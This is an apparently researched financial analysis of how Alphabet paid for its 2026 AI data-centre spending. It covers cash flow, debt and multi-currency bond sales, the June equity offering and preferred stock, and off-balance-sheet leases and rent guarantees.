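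The cash flow statement doesn't show which spending operating cash covered first, and the assumption makes a large difference. If operating cash covered capex first, Alphabet's own business paid for every server and data centre it bought in the first half of 2026, and outside money paid for Wiz, the private stakes, the dividends and the larger reserves. If it first covered acquisitions, private stakes, staff share awards and dividends, which together cost $71.4 billion, only $13.5 billion was left for capex, and outside money paid for the other $67.1 billion, or 83% of capex.

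When Alphabet sold shares in June, it told investors that it would pay for its investments with operating cash flow, debt and equity, "in a balanced way". In the first nine months of the year, its operations produced $127.1 billion in cash, equal to 96% of its $132.0 billion of capex. After the third-quarter results, the independent analyst Luke Lango wrote that Alphabet was paying for its AI build-out "with shareholders' money instead of its own cash", as Gerut (2026) reported in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, but the cash flow figures make that claim hard to defend for the year so far.

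The amount by which Alphabet's capex exceeded its operating cash flow in the same period is a more useful measure, because it doesn't depend on how the money is labeled. This shortfall was zero in the first quarter, $5.9 billion in the second and $9.1 billion in the third.

### Free cash flow below zero

| Billions of dollars | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 52.4 | 45.8 | 39.1 | 42.3 |
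| Capital expenditure | 27.9 | 35.7 | 44.9 | 51.4 |
| Free cash flow | 24.6 | 10.1 | −5.9 | −9.1 |

Free cash flow over the four quarters through the third quarter of 2026 was still positive, at $19.7 billion, but 73% lower than over the previous four. It was $24.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025, which will soon drop out of the total, and negative $4.8 billion over the first three quarters of 2026 combined.

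Capex was the main cause, but not the only one in the third quarter. According to Phoenix, analysts had expected capex of $55.1 billion and free cash flow of −$2.7 billion. Alphabet spent less than that and still missed the free cash flow forecast by more than $6 billion, so operations must have generated about $10 billion less cash than analysts expected.

Operating cash flow fell 13% from a year earlier, even though operating income rose 30%, to $40.6 billion. Rijo traced the difference mainly to working capital, the money a company has tied up in things such as unpaid customer bills and unsold goods. Changes in these items absorbed $17.4 billion in the quarter, after releasing $3.8 billion a year earlier.

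Alphabet should get some of that cash back when it sells its inventory. It now sells complete systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs, to other companies. The chips it installs in its own data centres count as capex, but those it holds for sale count as inventory, and buying or making them reduces operating cash flow. Inventory grew from $2.4 billion in December to $13.3 billion in September. The company did not explain the increase in its results, but most of it is probably TPU hardware. Without the $11.0 billion that went into inventory, free cash flow for the nine months would have been about $6.2 billion instead of −$4.8 billion.

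Other payments will not recur in the same form. Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026) notes that Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine over its Android phone software, part of the large sum it owed in fines and settlements at the start of the year. If Alphabet made the whole payment in the third quarter, its free cash flow for that quarter would have been about −$3.9 billion without the fine.

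These explanations make the figures look less severe, but they don't reverse the trend. If operations had produced as much cash as in the third quarter of 2025, $48.4 billion, Alphabet would still have fallen $2.9 billion short of its capex. At the end of June, Alphabet also had $29.1 billion of property and equipment that it had not yet paid for, up from $24.1 billion in March and $10.6 billion in June 2025. The cash flow statement counts these purchases as capex only when Alphabet pays for them, so the increase in unpaid bills raised free cash flow. If those bills had stayed level in the second quarter, free cash flow would have been nearly −$11 billion.

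Meanwhile, Alphabet raised its 2026 spending forecast twice. In February, it expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion. It raised the forecast with its first-quarter results, according to S&P Global's *Alphabet postQ snapshot* (2026), and again with its second-quarter results in July, according to Kataria's *Alphabet postQ* (2026). The July forecast was $195 billion to $205 billion, and Alphabet kept it there in October. The midpoint had risen by $20 billion, or 11%, since February.

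Alphabet had spent $132.0 billion on capex by September, so it needs to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter to reach its planned range of $195 billion to $205 billion. Even at the lower end, fourth-quarter operating cash flow would have to be 20% higher than a year earlier for that quarter's free cash flow to reach zero. In the first nine months, operating cash flow grew by 13%. If it keeps growing at that rate, it will come to about $186 billion for the whole year, and free cash flow will be between −$9 billion and −$19 billion. If operating cash flow had grown by 31% again, as it did in 2025, free cash flow would have stayed positive even under the higher capex plan.

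Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from notes and $12.4 billion from new shares in the third quarter, far more than the $9.1 billion it was short. This left $32.0 billion before dividends and other outlays, which makes sense given that it had much higher capex to pay for in the next quarter. Gerut also gives a figure of $300 billion for capex in 2027, although it is not clear whether this is Alphabet's own forecast. Chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi promised more detail with the fourth-quarter results. Operating cash flow over the past four quarters was about $180 billion, so it would have to grow by two thirds to cover $300 billion of capex.

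### Net cash and the SpaceX shares

Borrowing does not immediately change net cash, because cash and debt rise by the same amount. Net cash falls when the company spends the money on something other than marketable securities. It rises when the company sells new shares or its marketable securities gain value.

| Billions of dollars | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and marketable securities | 126.8 | 126.8 | 242.5 |
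| Debt, including notes due within a year | 48.5 | 79.5 | 100.2 |
| Net cash | 78.3 | 47.3 | 142.3 |

(The March debt figure includes $2.0 billion for the notes due later in 2026. Counting only long-term debt, net cash was $80.3 billion in December and $144.3 billion in June.)

On these numbers, Alphabet doubled its debt in half a year and still ended up with far more net cash, largely because of shares it already owned. Cash and marketable securities rose by $115.6 billion, but only about $35 billion of that was cash or bonds. The other $80.8 billion was an increase in marketable shares, from $6.3 billion to $87.1 billion, and most of it came from Alphabet's long-held stake in the rocket company SpaceX. By June the stake had a public market price, and $80.0 billion of it counted as marketable securities.

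Short-term restrictions kept Alphabet from freely selling those shares in June. (A further $14.1 billion of SpaceX shares, with restrictions lasting into 2027, is recorded elsewhere on the balance sheet and is not part of the total.) The value of the shares can also change quickly, and Alphabet recorded a loss of $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in the third quarter. Alphabet could presumably sell the shares in time or borrow against them, but they are less useful than cash for paying for servers.

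Alphabet's net cash rose between December and June if the marketable shares it holds are counted, but without them it fell from $72.0 billion to $55.2 billion. It fell even though Alphabet raised $49.6 billion by selling its own shares. Alphabet was still far from being in difficulty, but if it had borrowed that amount instead, it would have used up nearly all of its net cash excluding shareholdings in six months, leaving less than $6 billion.

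Net cash probably fell a little further in the third quarter. Free cash flow and the new shares together added $3.3 billion. Dividends and payments on staff share awards averaged $8.6 billion a quarter in the first half. If they continued at a similar rate, net cash would have fallen by about $5 billion, before any acquisitions, new stakes in private companies or changes in the value of existing ones.

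### The interest bill

Alphabet's interest costs have grown quickly from a very low base. Multiplying each group of notes outstanding in June by its average coupon gives the following estimate of annual interest.

| Notes | Yearly interest |
|---|---|
| Sold in 2016 and 2020 | $0.2 billion |
| Sold in 2025 | $1.6 billion |
| Sold in February 2026 | $1.4 billion |
| Sold in the second quarter of 2026 | $0.8 billion |
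| **Total** (rounded) | **$3.9 billion** |

That is more than five times Alphabet's interest expense for 2025. The reported expense for 2026 will be lower than the coupon total, partly because Alphabet did not owe all of this money for the whole year and partly because accounting rules count some interest on unfinished buildings as part of the buildings' cost.

Alphabet's operating income was $80.5 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $161 billion at a yearly rate. A full year's interest on June's debt would take about 2.5% of that. With the third-quarter notes, annual interest would rise to roughly $5.1 billion, or just over 3% of operating income, if their average interest rate matched that of the year's earlier notes. If Alphabet borrowed another $100 billion at 5%, interest would still take only a little more than 6%.

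Alphabet also earns interest, which in 2025 came to roughly 4% of its average holdings. At that rate, the $155 billion of cash and bonds it held in June would earn about $6 billion a year, more than the annual interest on its notes. Alphabet will pay more interest than it earns if it spends its reserves and keeps the debt. The preferred stock's 6.25% dividend is a separate expense of about $1.2 billion a year, nearly as much as the interest on all the February notes.

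Depreciation reduces Alphabet's profits much more than interest does. It was $8.4 billion in the third quarter, up 49% from a year earlier and more than six times the estimated quarterly interest. Most of the equipment Alphabet bought in 2026 still has years of depreciation to come.

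## Why Alphabet borrows with cash in hand, and why it also sold shares

At the end of 2025, Alphabet had enough cash and marketable securities to repay all its debt and still keep $78 billion. Instead of spending more of its savings on data centres, it borrowed in nine currencies over the next eleven months, stopped buying back its own shares, and in June 2026 began selling new ones.

### The cost of $10 billion

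Suppose Alphabet needs $10 billion for servers. If it uses its savings, it loses the interest they earn, which was roughly 4% in 2025. That is $400 million a year, or $316 million after the 21% US federal tax on company profits. If it borrows for ten years at 4.8%, the coupon on its February notes due in 2036, it pays $480 million a year, or $379 million after tax, because interest reduces taxable profit.

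Borrowing therefore costs $63 million a year more than spending savings, and Alphabet still has the $10 billion in reserve.

Alphabet pays no interest on new shares and never has to repay the money, but the buyers own part of all its future profits. The research firm Boardroom Alpha, on its page for Alphabet's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), put the company's market value at $4.4 trillion. At that value, $10 billion buys about 0.23% of the company. That share of Alphabet's 2025 net income was $300 million, which makes selling shares look cheaper than borrowing.

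Selling shares probably costs Alphabet more than borrowing, because investors who pay 33 times a company's yearly profit expect that profit to grow. If the shares return 8% a year, the stake that Alphabet sold for $10 billion will be worth $21.6 billion in 2036. A loan of the same size at the after-tax rate of 3.8%, with the interest left to accumulate, would come to $14.5 billion. Selling shares is cheaper only if they return less than 3.8% a year.

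Cancelling $10 billion of buybacks has nearly the same effect as selling $10 billion of shares, since either way there are 0.23% more shares than there would have been. Cancelling buybacks also avoids bankers' fees and the 1% US tax on them.

| Source of $10 billion | Yearly payments or lost income, after tax | Longer-term effect |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | $316 million of lost interest | Reserves are $10 billion smaller |
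| Ten-year notes at 4.8% | $379 million of interest | Alphabet repays $10 billion in 2036 |
| New shares | About $23 million of dividends at the 2025 rate | New owners hold 0.23% of the company |
| Cancelled buybacks | About $23 million of dividends at the 2025 rate | Owners who would have sold keep 0.23% |

### Reasons to keep the savings and borrow

Chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi told investors in June that Alphabet aimed to keep "one of the strongest balance sheets in the world", with ample cash, several sources of funding and prudent borrowing. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said this was an advantage while customers wanted more AI computing than Google could supply.

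The summer of 2026 gave a concrete example of why cash is useful. In July, Alphabet's larger spending plan helped push down technology bond prices, and investors became less willing to buy AI-related debt, as Dina (2026) reported in *Alphabet borrowed $25bn for AI. Even it had to pay up*. With its cash, Alphabet could wait until demand recovered in August. A company with no savings and a chip order to pay for in July would have had to accept whatever terms lenders offered. Compared with that risk, $63 million a year for each $10 billion seems a reasonable price.

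Outside analysts add that long bonds fix the cost of borrowing for decades, and Global Finance's *Alphabet Taps Debt Markets With 100-Year Issuance* makes this point about the February sale. Fixing the rate has so far worked in Alphabet's favour. Kitson's (2026) *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow* reports that Alphabet's 4.1% dollar note due in 2031 was trading at about 95.43 cents on the dollar in early November. That price implies a yield of about 5.3%, so borrowing the same $3 billion in November would have cost roughly $36 million a year more. Alphabet could not have known this in February, and if rates had fallen it would have been stuck with the higher coupon.

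Global Finance also compares the long bonds to the way companies finance infrastructure. The comparison fits Alphabet's buildings better than the servers inside them. Servers account for most of its capex, and the company will have to replace them several times before its 40-year notes mature.

Michael Brown, an analyst at the broker Pepperstone, suggested that Alphabet may also have issued the sterling bonds because it expects inflation to reduce the real value of what it must repay. Lenders ask for a higher coupon to make up for the inflation they expect, so Alphabet gains only if inflation turns out higher than they expected. On the 100-year bond, most of that gain would come from the interest payments rather than the final repayment.

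Alphabet's need to find new lenders explains more of what it did. Large investors usually limit how much they lend to any one company, and other technology companies were asking the same investors for money. Dina reported that the hyperscalers sold about $194 billion of bonds in the first seven months of 2026, nearly 80% more than a year earlier. Alphabet had raised more than $114 billion since the start of 2025, the most of any AI-related borrower.

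### Bond sales from May to November

| 2026 | Amount | Billions of US dollars | Tranches |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | €9.0 billion | 10.2 | 6 |
| May | C$8.5 billion | 6.0 | 4 |
| May | ¥576.5 billion | 3.6 | 7 |
| August | $25.0 billion | 25.0 | 10 |
| August | A$5.5 billion | 3.9 | 4 |
| November | €6.0 billion | 6.7 | 7 |
| November | HK$16.0 billion | 2.0 | 3 |
| November | S$2.28 billion | 1.8 | 4 |
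| November | C$6.0 billion | 4.2 | 4 |

(The May amounts use exchange rates from the end of June, and the others use rates at about the time of sale.)

Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in €9 Billion Offering and Inaugural C$8.5 Billion Offering* (2026) gives the terms of the first two sales. The euro notes mature between 2030 and 2063, with coupons from 3.2% for the earliest to 4.8% for the latest. The Canadian notes mature between 2031 and 2056 and pay between 3.65% and 5%. Alphabet's first yen notes followed about two weeks later, with coupons from 1.965% for three years to 4.599% for 40 years. Alphabet's *Capital/Financing Update 2026* (2026) states a total of ¥576.9 billion for the yen notes, but the seven tranches it lists add up to ¥576.5 billion.

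On 6 August Alphabet sold $25 billion of dollar notes with maturities of two to 40 years. Orders peaked at about $115 billion, although Alphabet had to offer higher yields than on some of its existing bonds. It told investors through its banks that it now planned to sell bonds in the United States twice a year, in line with the six months between its February and August sales. A regular schedule can help a frequent borrower, because investors who fear another large sale at any moment may hold back or demand a higher yield.

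Alphabet borrowed in smaller markets in the months in between. Later in August, it sold its first Australian dollar bonds and agreed to pay 6.9% on the 20-year tranche, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Alphabet raises $3.9 billion in inaugural Australian dollar bond* (2026). In November it made four sales in less than three weeks. It sold euro notes first, on 2 November, with maturities of two to 19 years, and received more than €17 billion of orders. *Alphabet Launches EUR6 Bln Bond Sale Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026), a dpa-AFX report, put that sale at $6.7 billion. Ten days later Alphabet borrowed in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars for the first time, and on 19 November it sold Canadian dollar notes again, worth US$4.19 billion according to BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026).

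The Asian sales show the appeal and limits of borrowing from new lenders. Gary Ng, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that fewer borrowers compete for money in Asia's local-currency markets than in the dollar market, and that investors there rarely get to lend to a highly rated global technology company in their own currency (吳, *Alphabet公司首度港幣新幣債券 籌近40億美元拓寬AI融資*, 2026). Early orders came to about US$5 billion, including some from the banks arranging the sales (AsiaOne, *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b*, 2026). Final orders for the Hong Kong notes were more than HK$32.5 billion, about twice the amount on sale (金融界, *Alphabet(GOOGL.US)首次发行港元及新加坡元债券 筹资近40亿美元拓宽AI融资渠道*, 2026). In the dollar market in August, orders were nearly five times the amount on sale. The two Asian sales together raised $3.8 billion, enough to cover about a week of Alphabet's capex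 at the third-quarter rate of nearly $4 billion a week.

The foreign-currency bonds weren't all cheap either. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Prices First Hong Kong and Singapore Dollar Bond Sales* (2026) gives ten-year yields of 5.2% in Hong Kong dollars and 3.4% in Singapore dollars. Hong Kong ties its currency to the US dollar, so its interest rates stay fairly close to American ones and Alphabet takes little exchange-rate risk on those bonds. The Singapore dollar bonds have a lower yield, but like the Swiss franc notes, they carry the risk that the currency will rise before Alphabet repays them.

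Alphabet reported selling $45 billion of dollar notes and $35.8 billion of notes in other currencies in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026). The dollar total equals February's $20 billion plus August's $25 billion. In other currencies, Alphabet raised about $11.5 billion from sterling and franc notes in February, about $20 billion from three sales in May by Ashkenazi's estimate, and $3.9 billion from the Australian notes. These add up to $35.4 billion, and rounding and exchange rates can easily account for the remaining $0.4 billion.

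November's sales added about $14.7 billion, bringing the year's total to $95.5 billion. If Alphabet repaid nothing in the meantime, its long-term debt was about $140 billion by the end of November.

### Why companies usually sell shares last

Most established companies that need money use their own cash first, then borrow, and sell shares only as a last resort. Economists call this the pecking order. Tax is part of the reason, since interest reduces a company's tax bill and dividends do not. Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf gave another explanation in 1984, based on managers knowing more about their company than investors do.

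If a company's shares are worth either $80 or $120 and only its managers know which, investors might pay $100. If the true value is $120, selling at that price gives the buyers $20 a share at the expense of existing owners, so the managers would rather borrow. But if it is $80, the sale benefits the existing owners. Investors understand this, so when a company announces a share sale, they suspect the shares are worth $80, and the price falls. Bonds cause less suspicion because a lender to a strong company is repaid the same fixed amount whether the shares are worth $80 or $120.

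Alphabet followed this order for a while. It cut its buybacks in late 2025, increased its borrowing, and then stopped buybacks. Unusually, it then sold shares while lenders were still eager. Two months later, they offered it more than four times the $25 billion it wanted to borrow.

Ashkenazi described the share sale as a "proactive move" that would give Alphabet more financial flexibility. The most convincing explanation is that Alphabet was preparing for future spending, since it said when announcing the sale that it expected capex to rise significantly again in 2027. If it borrowed as much as it could in 2026, lenders might be less willing in 2027, whereas raising money from shares increases the amount it can safely borrow later. Selling shares also shifts some of the risk of the AI investments to shareholders, because Alphabet must pay its bondholders in full even if the data centres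 earn less than it hopes, but it owes the buyers of its common shares nothing.

Alphabet's share price also made selling shares attractive. According to Boardroom Alpha, shareholders had earned 126% in a year, so the company could raise the same amount with fewer than half as many new shares as a year earlier. Under the pecking-order argument, this would be a reason for buyers to be careful. But Meta also announced plans in October for about $97.5 billion of share sales, according to The News International's *Alphabet raises $4.19 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026), which suggests that the scale of AI spending matters more than anything particular to Alphabet's shares.

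### What Alphabet sold in June

On 1 June, Alphabet (2026) announced a sale of up to $80 billion in stock: $15 billion of common stock, $15 billion of preferred stock, $10 billion of stock for the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, and up to $40 billion of shares to be sold gradually on the stock exchange.

Berkshire spent $5 billion on Class A shares, which carry a vote, at $351.81 each, and $5 billion on Class C shares, which carry no vote, at $348.20 each. It received about 28.6 million shares in total. It had been buying Alphabet shares since the third quarter of 2025. Its purchase may have helped Alphabet beyond the $10 billion it raised, because a large, experienced investor agreeing to a fixed price gives other buyers some reassurance that the shares are not overpriced.

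Each share of Alphabet's preferred stock has a face value of $1,000 and pays a 6.25% dividend, or $62.50 a year. Alphabet sold the stock in twentieths, called depositary shares, with a face value of $50 each. Around 15 May 2029, every preferred share automatically converts into common stock, so bankers call it "mandatory convertible". The number of common shares holders receive depends on the common stock's price at that time.

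For illustration, assume a starting price of $350 and an upper threshold of $420. These are not Alphabet's actual terms.

| Share price in May 2029 | Common shares per preferred share | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | 2.857 | $714 |
| $350 | 2.857 | $1,000 |
| $400 | 2.500 | $1,000 |
| $500 | 2.381 | $1,190 |

If the share price is below $350, preferred stockholders lose as much as ordinary shareholders do. Between $350 and $420 they receive exactly $1,000 worth of shares, and above $420 they gain again. They give up the first 20% of any rise in return for about $184 of dividends over the three years. Alphabet issues up to a sixth fewer shares than if it had sold common stock at $350, but in exchange it pays a dividend that it can't deduct from its taxable profit. On $10 billion of preferred stock, that dividend is $625 million a year, compared with $379 million for the ten-year notes.

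Alphabet also used part of the proceeds to buy capped calls from banks. These are options on its own shares that pay out if the price rises, up to a limit, which offsets some of the cost of the conversion. In the same example, suppose the payout starts at $420 and stops growing at $500. If the shares reach $500, Alphabet must hand over stock worth $1,190 for each preferred share, but it receives $190 from the banks, so the net cost is still $1,000. At $600, the stock is worth $1,429 and the banks still pay only $190.

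### The $40 billion programme and staff taxes

Under an at-the-market programme, a company's banks sell new shares in small amounts at the current market price. Alphabet planned to start in the third quarter and said the main purpose was to change how it covers the tax on employees' share awards, rather than to buy servers. It expected to use about $30 billion of the proceeds for taxes due in 2026.

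Suppose an employee receives 100 shares worth $350 each and owes 40% in tax. Alphabet keeps 40 of the shares, gives the employee 60, and pays the tax authorities $14,000 of its own cash. The effect is the same as issuing 100 shares and buying 40 back. Under the new arrangement, Alphabet still pays the $14,000, but it also sells 40 new shares on the market to recover the money, so the share count rises by 100 instead of 60.

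Alphabet called this "an administrative change", which is accurate but understates its importance. The old method was a form of buyback, which the company is now reversing by selling new shares. The amounts came to $12.1 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. Alphabet can spend the cash it recovers on data centres, so headlines that described the whole package as money for AI were not really wrong. But at least three quarters of the $40 billion would replace cash that Alphabet was already paying out for its staff.

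### Three totals for one sale

News reports give the size of the June sale as $80 billion, $84.75 billion or $90 billion, each of which is correct for a different date. Alphabet increased the sale when it set the prices, and the banks then used their options to buy 15% more of the common and preferred stock. Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026) gives the totals and the final size of each part. The common and preferred amounts in the middle column are those final sizes divided by 1.15.

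| Billions of dollars | Announced | After pricing | With the banks' options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common stock | 15.0 | 18.0 | 20.7 |
| Preferred stock | 15.0 | 16.75 | 19.3 |
| Berkshire Hathaway | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| At-the-market programme | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| **Total** | **80.0** | **84.75** | **90.0** |

Only the items in the first three rows had raised money by 30 June. They total $50.0 billion, but Alphabet recorded receipts of $49.6 billion, and the difference presumably went on fees. It raised another $12.4 billion from new shares in the third quarter, which would leave up to $27.6 billion of the at-the-market programme unused.

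Dina's *Alphabet raises record $85B in equity for AI infrastructure* (2026) calls the sale the largest equity offering in history, ahead of the roughly $70 billion that the Brazilian oil company Petrobras raised in 2010. Alphabet had raised $62 billion by the end of September, so the sale is a record only if the total includes shares that Alphabet had permission to sell but had not yet sold.

### No buybacks, and how shareholders responded

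Alphabet spent $40.2 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same period of 2026, though it kept paying its dividend. In June, Ashkenazi said that the company put investment in its existing business first, then weighed acquisitions, other investments and payments to shareholders. As in late 2025, the board's limit on buybacks was not the reason for the change. Buying back shares while selling new ones would also have made little sense, because Alphabet would have paid fees to end up where it started.

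The full $90 billion in new shares is about 2% of Alphabet's $4.4 trillion valuation. The change for existing shareholders is larger, because continuing buybacks at the 2025 rate would have retired roughly another 1% of the company's shares in a year at the same valuation.

Orders for the new stock exceeded the amount on offer, even after Alphabet increased it. By 4 June, within days of the pricing, the banks had also used all their options to buy extra stock, though they had 30 days to decide on the common stock. Banks can usually buy the extra shares either from the company at the offer price or on the market, and they choose whichever is cheaper. Their decision therefore suggests that the shares did not fall below the offer price in those first days, although the pecking-order argument would have led investors to fear that they would.

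Shareholders were much less patient in the autumn. On 29 October, the day after Alphabet published its third-quarter results, its shares had their largest one-day fall ever, losing about $500 billion in market value, Kitson reported. Kitson attributed the fall to slow growth in search and high spending, not the share sale. But a lower price makes the rest of the at-the-market programme more expensive for existing owners. Alphabet's shares fell almost 19% in October, so the company must issue about 23% more of them to raise the same amount.

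## Leases and guarantees that reported debt leaves out

Alphabet can also obtain data centres without raising money first, by renting them from the companies that build them. At the end of September 2026, it had signed $130.5 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026). These leases were not on its balance sheet, and they slightly exceeded its long-term debt of about $125 billion. Alphabet had also promised to pay other companies' rent if they failed to, and agreed to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of components and electricity.

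### How a lease reaches the balance sheet

US accounting rules treat a lease somewhat like a loan, but only from the day the tenant can use the property. If a company signs a lease in 2026 for a data centre that the landlord will finish in 2028, at a rent of $1 billion a year for ten years, the rules would not treat that lease like a loan until the company can use the data centre.

The company records no liability when it signs the lease, because the landlord has not yet delivered anything. It only describes the lease in a note to its accounts. When the landlord hands over the building in 2028, the lease commences and the company records a liability equal to the present value of the ten payments. Discounted at 5% a year, the first payment is worth $952 million, the tenth $614 million, and all ten $7.7 billion. The company also records an asset of about the same size for its right to use the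 building.

Even after a lease starts, Alphabet reports the liability separately from its long-term debt. At the end of June 2026, these liabilities totaled $20.6 billion.

Accounting rules let companies leave leases of a year or less off the balance sheet permanently. In June Alphabet signed a short-term lease that costs about $5.8 billion and begins in the third quarter, and it may only ever report that rent as an expense.

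### Renewals and guarantees of a building's value

The lease liability depends heavily on how long the company expects to stay, because it must count the years it cannot cancel plus any renewal it is "reasonably certain" to use. The rating agency Moody's takes "reasonably certain" to mean more than 70% certain in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026).

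American data-centre leases used to run for 10 to 15 years, and the liabilities tenants recorded usually matched how long they planned to stay. Moody's argued on 23 February, two weeks after Alphabet's bond sale, that AI has made this match less reliable. The main equipment in an AI data centre lasts four to six years, so tenants want shorter leases with options to renew. Renewing means buying a new generation of chips, and a company can truthfully say it doesn't know whether it will want to do that in 2033.

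Landlords and their lenders will not pay for a specialised building if all they have is a four-year lease, so the tenant often gives a residual value guarantee. Under this guarantee, the tenant pays the difference if it leaves and the building is then worth less than an agreed amount. Under US rules, the tenant records an expected payout only if it is "probable", and it cannot be probable unless the lease will probably end. Companies record most other financial guarantees on the balance sheet at their estimated value from the start.

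The table applies these rules to an invented lease. The rent is $1 billion a year for four years, with options to stay for 20. If the tenant leaves after four years, it guarantees that the building will be worth $8 billion. The discount rate is 5%.

| The tenant's judgement when the lease starts | Recorded liability |
|---|---|
| It is reasonably certain to stay for 20 years | $12.5 billion |
| It will probably leave, and the building will be worth $5 billion | $6.0 billion |
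| It is likely to stay, but not reasonably certain | $3.5 billion |

Moody's is worried about the case in the last row. A tenant that thinks renewal is 60% likely can leave both the later rent and the guarantee out of its reported debt, although it will probably have to pay one or the other. It avoids both payments only if it leaves while the building is still worth at least $8 billion. That could happen if AI computing remains scarce and another tenant wants the space. But a tenant is most likely to leave when demand for AI computing is weak, and the building would probably have lost value by then.

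### Totals for five companies

Moody's added up the lease commitments of Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle, without discounting future payments.

| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating leases already started | 172 | 202 |
| Finance leases already started | 62 | 105 |
| Leases not yet started | 231 | 662 |
| **Total** | **465** | **969** |

(A finance lease is close to a purchase, for example because the tenant will use the asset for most of its life. An operating lease is closer to ordinary renting.)

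Nearly all of the growth came from leases that had not started. These leases totaled $662 billion, or 113% of Moody's measure of the five companies' debt, which already includes leases in progress. Moody's acknowledged in a note that this comparison somewhat overstates the leases, because only the discounted value of the payments will count as debt. With ten equal yearly payments and a 5% discount rate, the ratio would fall to about 87%.

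Moody's expected higher earnings to offset part of the new debt, but said the growth and profitability of the AI market were very uncertain. It added that a company can't sell a rented data centre or pledge it to a lender. It said it might include likely lease renewals and guarantee payments in its own measure of debt, even where accounting rules leave them out.

KBRA, a smaller rating agency, reached a similar view in August. Its *AI Credit* covers Moody's five companies plus the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom. The seven companies' capital expenditure had risen from about $243 billion at the end of 2024 to $574 billion by June 2026, and Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta accounted for about 89% of it. KBRA considered the growth of off-balance-sheet commitments an increasingly important credit question because those commitments extend well beyond current capital expenditure and borrowing.

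### Alphabet's commitments beside its bonds

| Billions of dollars | Late 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term debt | 46.5 (December) | 98.2 | about 125 |
| Leases signed but not started | 42.6 (September) | 85.2 | 130.5 |
| Signed guarantees of data-centre payments | 16.9 (December) | 43.8 | 48.0 |
| Guarantees for power equipment | 5.7 (December) | 7.6 | 22.8 |
| Long-term purchase commitments | not comparable | 707.0 | 924.4 |

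*Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the lease figure for September 2025. The figure for power guarantees in December comes from edgar.tools' *Commitments and Contingencies*, a copy of a note in Alphabet's annual report. The only purchase commitments listed in that note were $7.7 billion of content licences, while the 2026 figures also cover supply and energy contracts.

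Alphabet's unstarted leases grew by $45.3 billion between June and September 2026, more than the $31.5 billion raised by the February bonds, which received far more attention. The leases will start between 2026 and 2031 and last from one to 26 years. If Alphabet paid the rent evenly over 10 to 15 years, the $130.5 billion of unstarted leases would become a liability of roughly $90 billion to $100 billion at a 5% discount rate. If leases are counted as debt, this would add about three quarters to Alphabet's present debt without another bond sale, though the increase would take several years and Alphabet would repay some of its older debt in the meantime.

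The purchase commitments are much larger, but they shouldn't be added to debt, because Alphabet receives something it can use or sell for each payment. Most are long-term agreements for production capacity and components, and they overlap with the capex Alphabet has already forecast to investors. In June, Alphabet expected to fulfil most of its supply and content contracts by the end of 2030. If the whole $924.4 billion fell due by then, Alphabet would owe about $217 billion a year, slightly more than the $195 billion to $205 billion of capex planned for 2026. The true yearly figure is lower, since some energy contracts run until 2054, and part of the money will buy components for AI systems that Alphabet sells to customers. Still, the contracts limit how far Alphabet could cut its spending if demand for AI were weaker than expected.

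PYMNTS's *Google Pushes Future Spending Commitments to $811 Billion* (2026) gives a total $104 billion higher than Alphabet's June figure, probably mostly because it includes open purchase orders as well as supply agreements. The difference between Rijo's two September totals, $924.4 billion and $1.08 trillion, probably has the same cause.

As of June, Alphabet had also agreed to invest up to $20.0 billion in a private company it did not name, if that company meets operational and financial targets by 2030.

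### Paying other companies' rent

Alphabet guarantees the rent on data centres that other companies lease, and calls these guarantees backstops. If a tenant stops paying, Alphabet pays. The guarantees help Google sell its TPU chips in competition with Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *Google has promised to pay $44bn of rent on buildings*.

Many companies that want to run AI data centres are young or unprofitable, and lenders doubt that they will pay rent for ten years or more. Google's guarantee lets the developer borrow at a lower interest rate. Cutting the rate on a $3 billion loan from 9% to 6%, for instance, would save $90 million a year. The project can then go ahead, and it buys TPUs. The Next Web gives three examples: guarantees of $3.2 billion at Lake Mariner in New York, $7 billion at River Bend in Louisiana and $1.4 billion in Texas. Together they make up about a quarter of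 June's total.

The total rose from $6.5 billion in September 2025 to $48.0 billion a year later. By then, Alphabet had also agreed to provide another $27.7 billion of backstops but had not yet signed them. The guarantees for power equipment instead help suppliers order equipment with long delivery times for Alphabet's own future electricity contracts. If Alphabet has to pay under these guarantees, it may receive some of the assets.

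At the end of June, Alphabet's balance sheet included a liability of $815 million for the data-centre backstops, under 2% of the $43.8 billion maximum. This is an estimate of their fair value, roughly what another company would charge to take them over. For example, a 5% chance of losing 40% of the guaranteed amount has an expected cost of 2% of that amount.

In December 2025, the liability Alphabet recorded for its guarantees was only 0.4% of the maximum it could have to pay. Its losses on the guarantees were $77 million in the first half of 2026, so most of the increase in the liability must have come from new guarantees. The newer guarantees therefore look riskier than the older ones, or at least seem to run longer.

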